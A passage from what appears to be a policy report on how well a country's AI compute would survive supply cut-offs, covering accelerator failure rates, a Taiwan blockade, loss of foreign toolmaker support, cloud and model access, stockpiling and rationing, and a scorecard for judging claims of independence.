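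The failure rate affects the country's relative size much less than the rival's growth does. Raising the failure rate from 3.3 to 10.5 percent lowers relative size by a fifth, while a rival that triples each year instead of growing 2.3 times lowers it by more than half. These figures may still overstate the country's position. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, much faster than raw computing power. Three years of growth at that rate would reduce the country's relative size to below 1 percent.

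### New production and operations

If the country can still make or buy P accelerators a year, its fleet next year is

K(t + 1) = (1 − f)K(t) + P

At a 5 percent annual failure rate, the one-gigawatt site described earlier would need about 21,000 replacement accelerators a year to keep all 417,000 running. At the yields assumed earlier, that takes only 1,000 logic wafers. Staying level with a rival that triples its stock would take about 855,000 accelerators in the first year. A programme could therefore pass a continuity test while producing only a fortieth of the accelerators it would need to compete.

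Poor operations can waste more compute than broken chips do. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training job on 100,000 accelerators has a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, for training. Their method restarts only the affected group of accelerators and raises this to 80 percent. A country that kept all its chips but lost the engineers or software behind such a method would lose almost half its training output.

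The amount of usable compute also depends on ordinary maintenance. *SIGMA* reports that the share of accelerators available for work rose from 86.3 to 98.3 percent as the team automated its handling of faulty machines. Going back to 86.3 percent would remove as much compute as two and a half years of accelerator failures at 5 percent a year.

### A blockade of Taiwan

Shipping would stop first. Accelerators and servers could not leave Taiwan, and dies from Arizona could not be sent there for packaging. Power would fail next, since Taiwan stores only about 11 days of natural gas.

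In *Lights Out*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Cancian and Heginbotham ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. They found that China could do serious harm by targeting energy, but that any blockade creates pressure to escalate, possibly into a large war. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that, according to the study, electricity production might fall to 20 percent of its normal level, at which all manufacturing would stop. TSMC uses about a tenth of the island's electricity, so keeping its fabs running would then take half of what was left, leaving less for hospitals and water pumps.

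Factories elsewhere would stop over the following weeks or months as they ran out of Taiwanese parts. SK Hynix, for example, needs base dies from TSMC for its newest memory.

A cut-off would affect data centres last, because some chips already sold would still be waiting to be installed. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running, if installation takes three months. If a blockade had begun then, installing the remaining chips would still have increased the world's working fleet by a quarter, provided they had already left Taiwan. Recovery would also be slow, because new accelerators would need at least half a year of wafer processing, packaging and installation after the fabs restarted.

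A blockade would stop nearly everyone's supply at once, so the comparison with a rival that triples its stock doesn't apply here. China is the main exception. Epoch AI finds that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. If the total is 20 million H100-equivalents, those shares are 14.4 million and 2 million. Suppose both countries lose 5 percent of their stock a year, the United States adds nothing, and China adds 480,000 a year, the amount in Huawei's reported plan for 2026. After three years the United States would have 12.3 million and China 3.1 million, so the American stock would fall from about seven times China's to about four times. This estimate is probably too low for the United States, which could still get some chips from Intel and Samsung, and may be too high for China, which is short of memory.

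Economists have estimated the wider damage, with quite different results.

| Estimate | Loss of world output in the first year | Stated assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Blockade, Bloomberg | 5% | Output of advanced electronics falls 60%, and of cars and other users of older chips 30%; the United States and China put 50% tariffs on each other |
| Blockade, Institute for Economics and Peace | 2.8% | China's economy shrinks 7% and Taiwan's nearly 40% (results, not assumptions) |
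| War between the United States and China, Bloomberg | 9.6% | Output outside China falls 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for other chip users; all trade between the two countries stops |

The assumptions come from Bloomberg Economics (2026) and the lower figure from Vision of Humanity. The 5 percent comes from Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg forecast. Bloomberg Economics assumes that output falls in proportion to chip supply, but notes that stockpiles could reduce the loss. Industries that use chips directly make up 5.3 percent of world output, so cutting their output by 30 to 60 percent would remove 1.6 to 3.2 percent of the world total. That is close to the Vision of Humanity figure, so much of Bloomberg's higher figure must come from effects on other industries, trade and financial markets.

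These figures don't show whether a country's AI services would continue. Bloomberg Economics estimates that the world would lose 62 percent of its cutting-edge logic chips, but the loss of new AI accelerators would be closer to total, because nearly all of them need packaging in Taiwan. Chatham House argues that companies can't easily stockpile or substitute chips, since a new chip can mean redesigning and recertifying software. That is true for a carmaker that uses a thousand types of chip, but less so for a data centre, which can store finished accelerators, although they lose value quickly.

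### Losing foreign service for chip tools

If toolmakers withdrew their engineers from a country's fabs, the machines would keep running at first. The fabs would first lose software updates and specialist advice. Then yields would fall, and eventually machines would fail as parts wore out.

Yield can fall substantially before any machine stops. In the earlier example, a rise from 0.05 to 0.1 defects per square centimetre cuts the number of good large dies on a wafer from 42 to 28. A fab could truthfully report that all its tools were working while making a third fewer accelerator dies.

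How many machines a fab loses depends on who replaces the missing engineers. ASML's local teams solve about 95 percent of problems themselves. If independent engineers did equally well and each lithography machine had ten serious faults a year, each machine would have an unsolved fault every two years on average. Without parts taken from other machines, 61 percent of the machines would still run after one year and 37 percent after two. The type of tool with the smallest share still working would limit the fab's output, so a fab with 90 percent of its etching machines and 60 percent of its inspection machines would run at about 60 percent of its normal output.

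The closest thing to a real test came in 2022, when American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from YMTC, a Chinese flash-memory maker, and it kept producing. This is encouraging for China, but flash memory does not need EUV machines, and YMTC could still buy from Japanese and European toolmakers. No chipmaker appears to have published the results of running a leading-edge line without its suppliers.

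The loss would affect the country's data centres about half a year later, when fewer new accelerators arrived. This cut-off is the slowest of the three to take effect and the easiest to overlook.

### Losing foreign cloud, software or models

Access to a foreign model can end within hours. The American order against Anthropic lasted 19 days for the company's more widely used model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe it as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Businesses that had built the models into their work stopped mid-task. Customers who reached the models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same moment, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier, so buying one model through three clouds would not have helped. Most continuity plans allowed for a provider failing, but not for its government forbidding it to serve.

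Washington restored access selectively, with a second letter on 26 June that exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that governments could use such exemptions to extract concessions, so a test should cover what the country would do if its neighbours regained access first.

Losing a foreign cloud is worse, because the hardware goes too. If a country can operate only a share s of its accelerators without foreign help, then it has

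K(t) = s × K₀(1 − f)^t

If a country has 100,000 accelerators and foreign companies run 70 percent of them, it has 30,000 left the day after a cut-off and 25,700 after three years. The compute that remains is in effect Clancy and Naugle's measure of sovereignty. They measure national power separately, by a country's total compute and number of frontier models, and a test needs both kinds of figure.

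Software on the country's own machines fails more gradually. Installed versions keep working until a licence expires or a fault appears that only the vendor can fix. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that stopped some of Meta's storage drives from saving new data. A country cut off before the fix arrived would have kept losing physically sound drives.

Open-weight models are the main fallback if a country loses access to other models, and they have improved. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Woodward and Rogoyski report British and American government tests of its hacking ability, which matters to a state that wants AI for cyber defence. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts,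 while the best closed models finished six or seven times. The gap is large for the hardest security work, but summarising medical records probably needs much less ability.

Someone still has to run the model. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes 2,800 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single copy needs

2,800 / 80 = 35 accelerators

before any space for users' conversations. The smallest system described earlier, with about 500 accelerators, could hold 14 copies at most. A government should find out in advance how many people those copies can serve.

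Governments could also restrict access to the open-weight fallback. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and China could stop releasing them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep lawfully obtained copies of the weights and the capacity to run them, rather than rely on a download site. They estimate that adapting such a model to a national language would cost single-digit millions of dollars. Independent testing and trained staff would cost tens of millions a year.

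### Spares, rationing and several suppliers

If 5 percent of a fleet's accelerators fail each year, keeping it at full strength for three years takes spares equal to 15 percent of the fleet. For the one-gigawatt site, that is about 63,000 accelerators, which would cost around $4.5 billion if the site's computing hardware costs $30 billion. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), based on two and a half years of error data from one American system, projects that large systems need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to handle failures even in normal times.

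It is usually better to install all the accelerators and decide beforehand which work to drop than to store spares, which become obsolete without doing any work. If essential services need 20 percent of the fleet, they could continue until 80 percent of the chips had failed. With Epoch AI's assumed lifespans, a new fleet would take just over six years to reach that point. Rationing costs almost nothing before a cut-off, but it only works if the government has the legal power to take capacity from other users and has already listed which work to drop.

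A failed drive, cable or power supply can idle a server full of expensive accelerators, so an operator should store years' worth of these cheap parts. Memory faults are harder to fix, because nobody can replace a single memory stack in a finished accelerator. Memory was the largest single cause of interruptions in Meta's data, at 23 percent, but in the American system it was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the chip. Because systems can differ this much, a country should keep its own failure records before deciding what to store.

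Old accelerators could make a good reserve. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that when power is scarce, operators replace chips that still work because newer ones earn more per kilowatt. In a cut-off, newer chips would be unavailable, so the old ones would be worth running again. A government could buy them cheaply and store them with their servers and cables.

Adding suppliers helps only if they don't share a weak point. Nvidia and AMD, for example, both depend on TSMC to make their accelerators. Similarly, a single government order could cut off access to two American models, but probably not to both an American and a Chinese model.

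### A scorecard for claims of independence

Most of what governments announce about compute independence describes effort. The table pairs common claims with evidence that would be harder to fake.

| Area | Weak sign | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | Number of accelerators in the country | Local staff run them for a month with all foreign logins blocked |
| New chips | Announced investment, or a factory opening | Finished accelerators, including memory and packaging, made without the named supplier |
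| Chip tools | A prototype, or a claimed percentage of local content | A production line that holds its yield for several months without the toolmaker's staff, software or new parts |
| Materials | A stockpile figure | Normal output through a real interruption, or on a second source that the fab has already approved |
| Model access | A contract or a promise from an ally | Essential services switched to a local model, with measured delay and error rates |
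| Emergency plans | A discussion exercise | A completed drill, with a published list of what failed |

Discussion exercises can still help find missing plans. DIGITIMES describes one from 2023 that examined how a blockade would affect Taiwan's chip materials, exports and production. But it takes a drill to find a login that nobody knew a server needed. A ministry might start by blocking the foreign model, remote logins and licence checks for one service for one day, and then lengthen the test.

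By this standard, SMEE's claimed local content and China's EUV prototype are weak evidence so far. TSMC's Arizona plan will be worth much more in a crisis once a packaging plant there has finished an Nvidia accelerator.

The helium shortage of 2026 provides better evidence, but only about one input, and other countries were still selling it. Huawei's Horinger site shows that China can run a large data centre on Chinese-designed accelerators, with a capacity that Epoch AI puts at 7 percent of that of the world's largest site. It does not show that China could build the site again without foreign memory. A scorecard would therefore give Horinger a high mark for operations but list new production as unproven.
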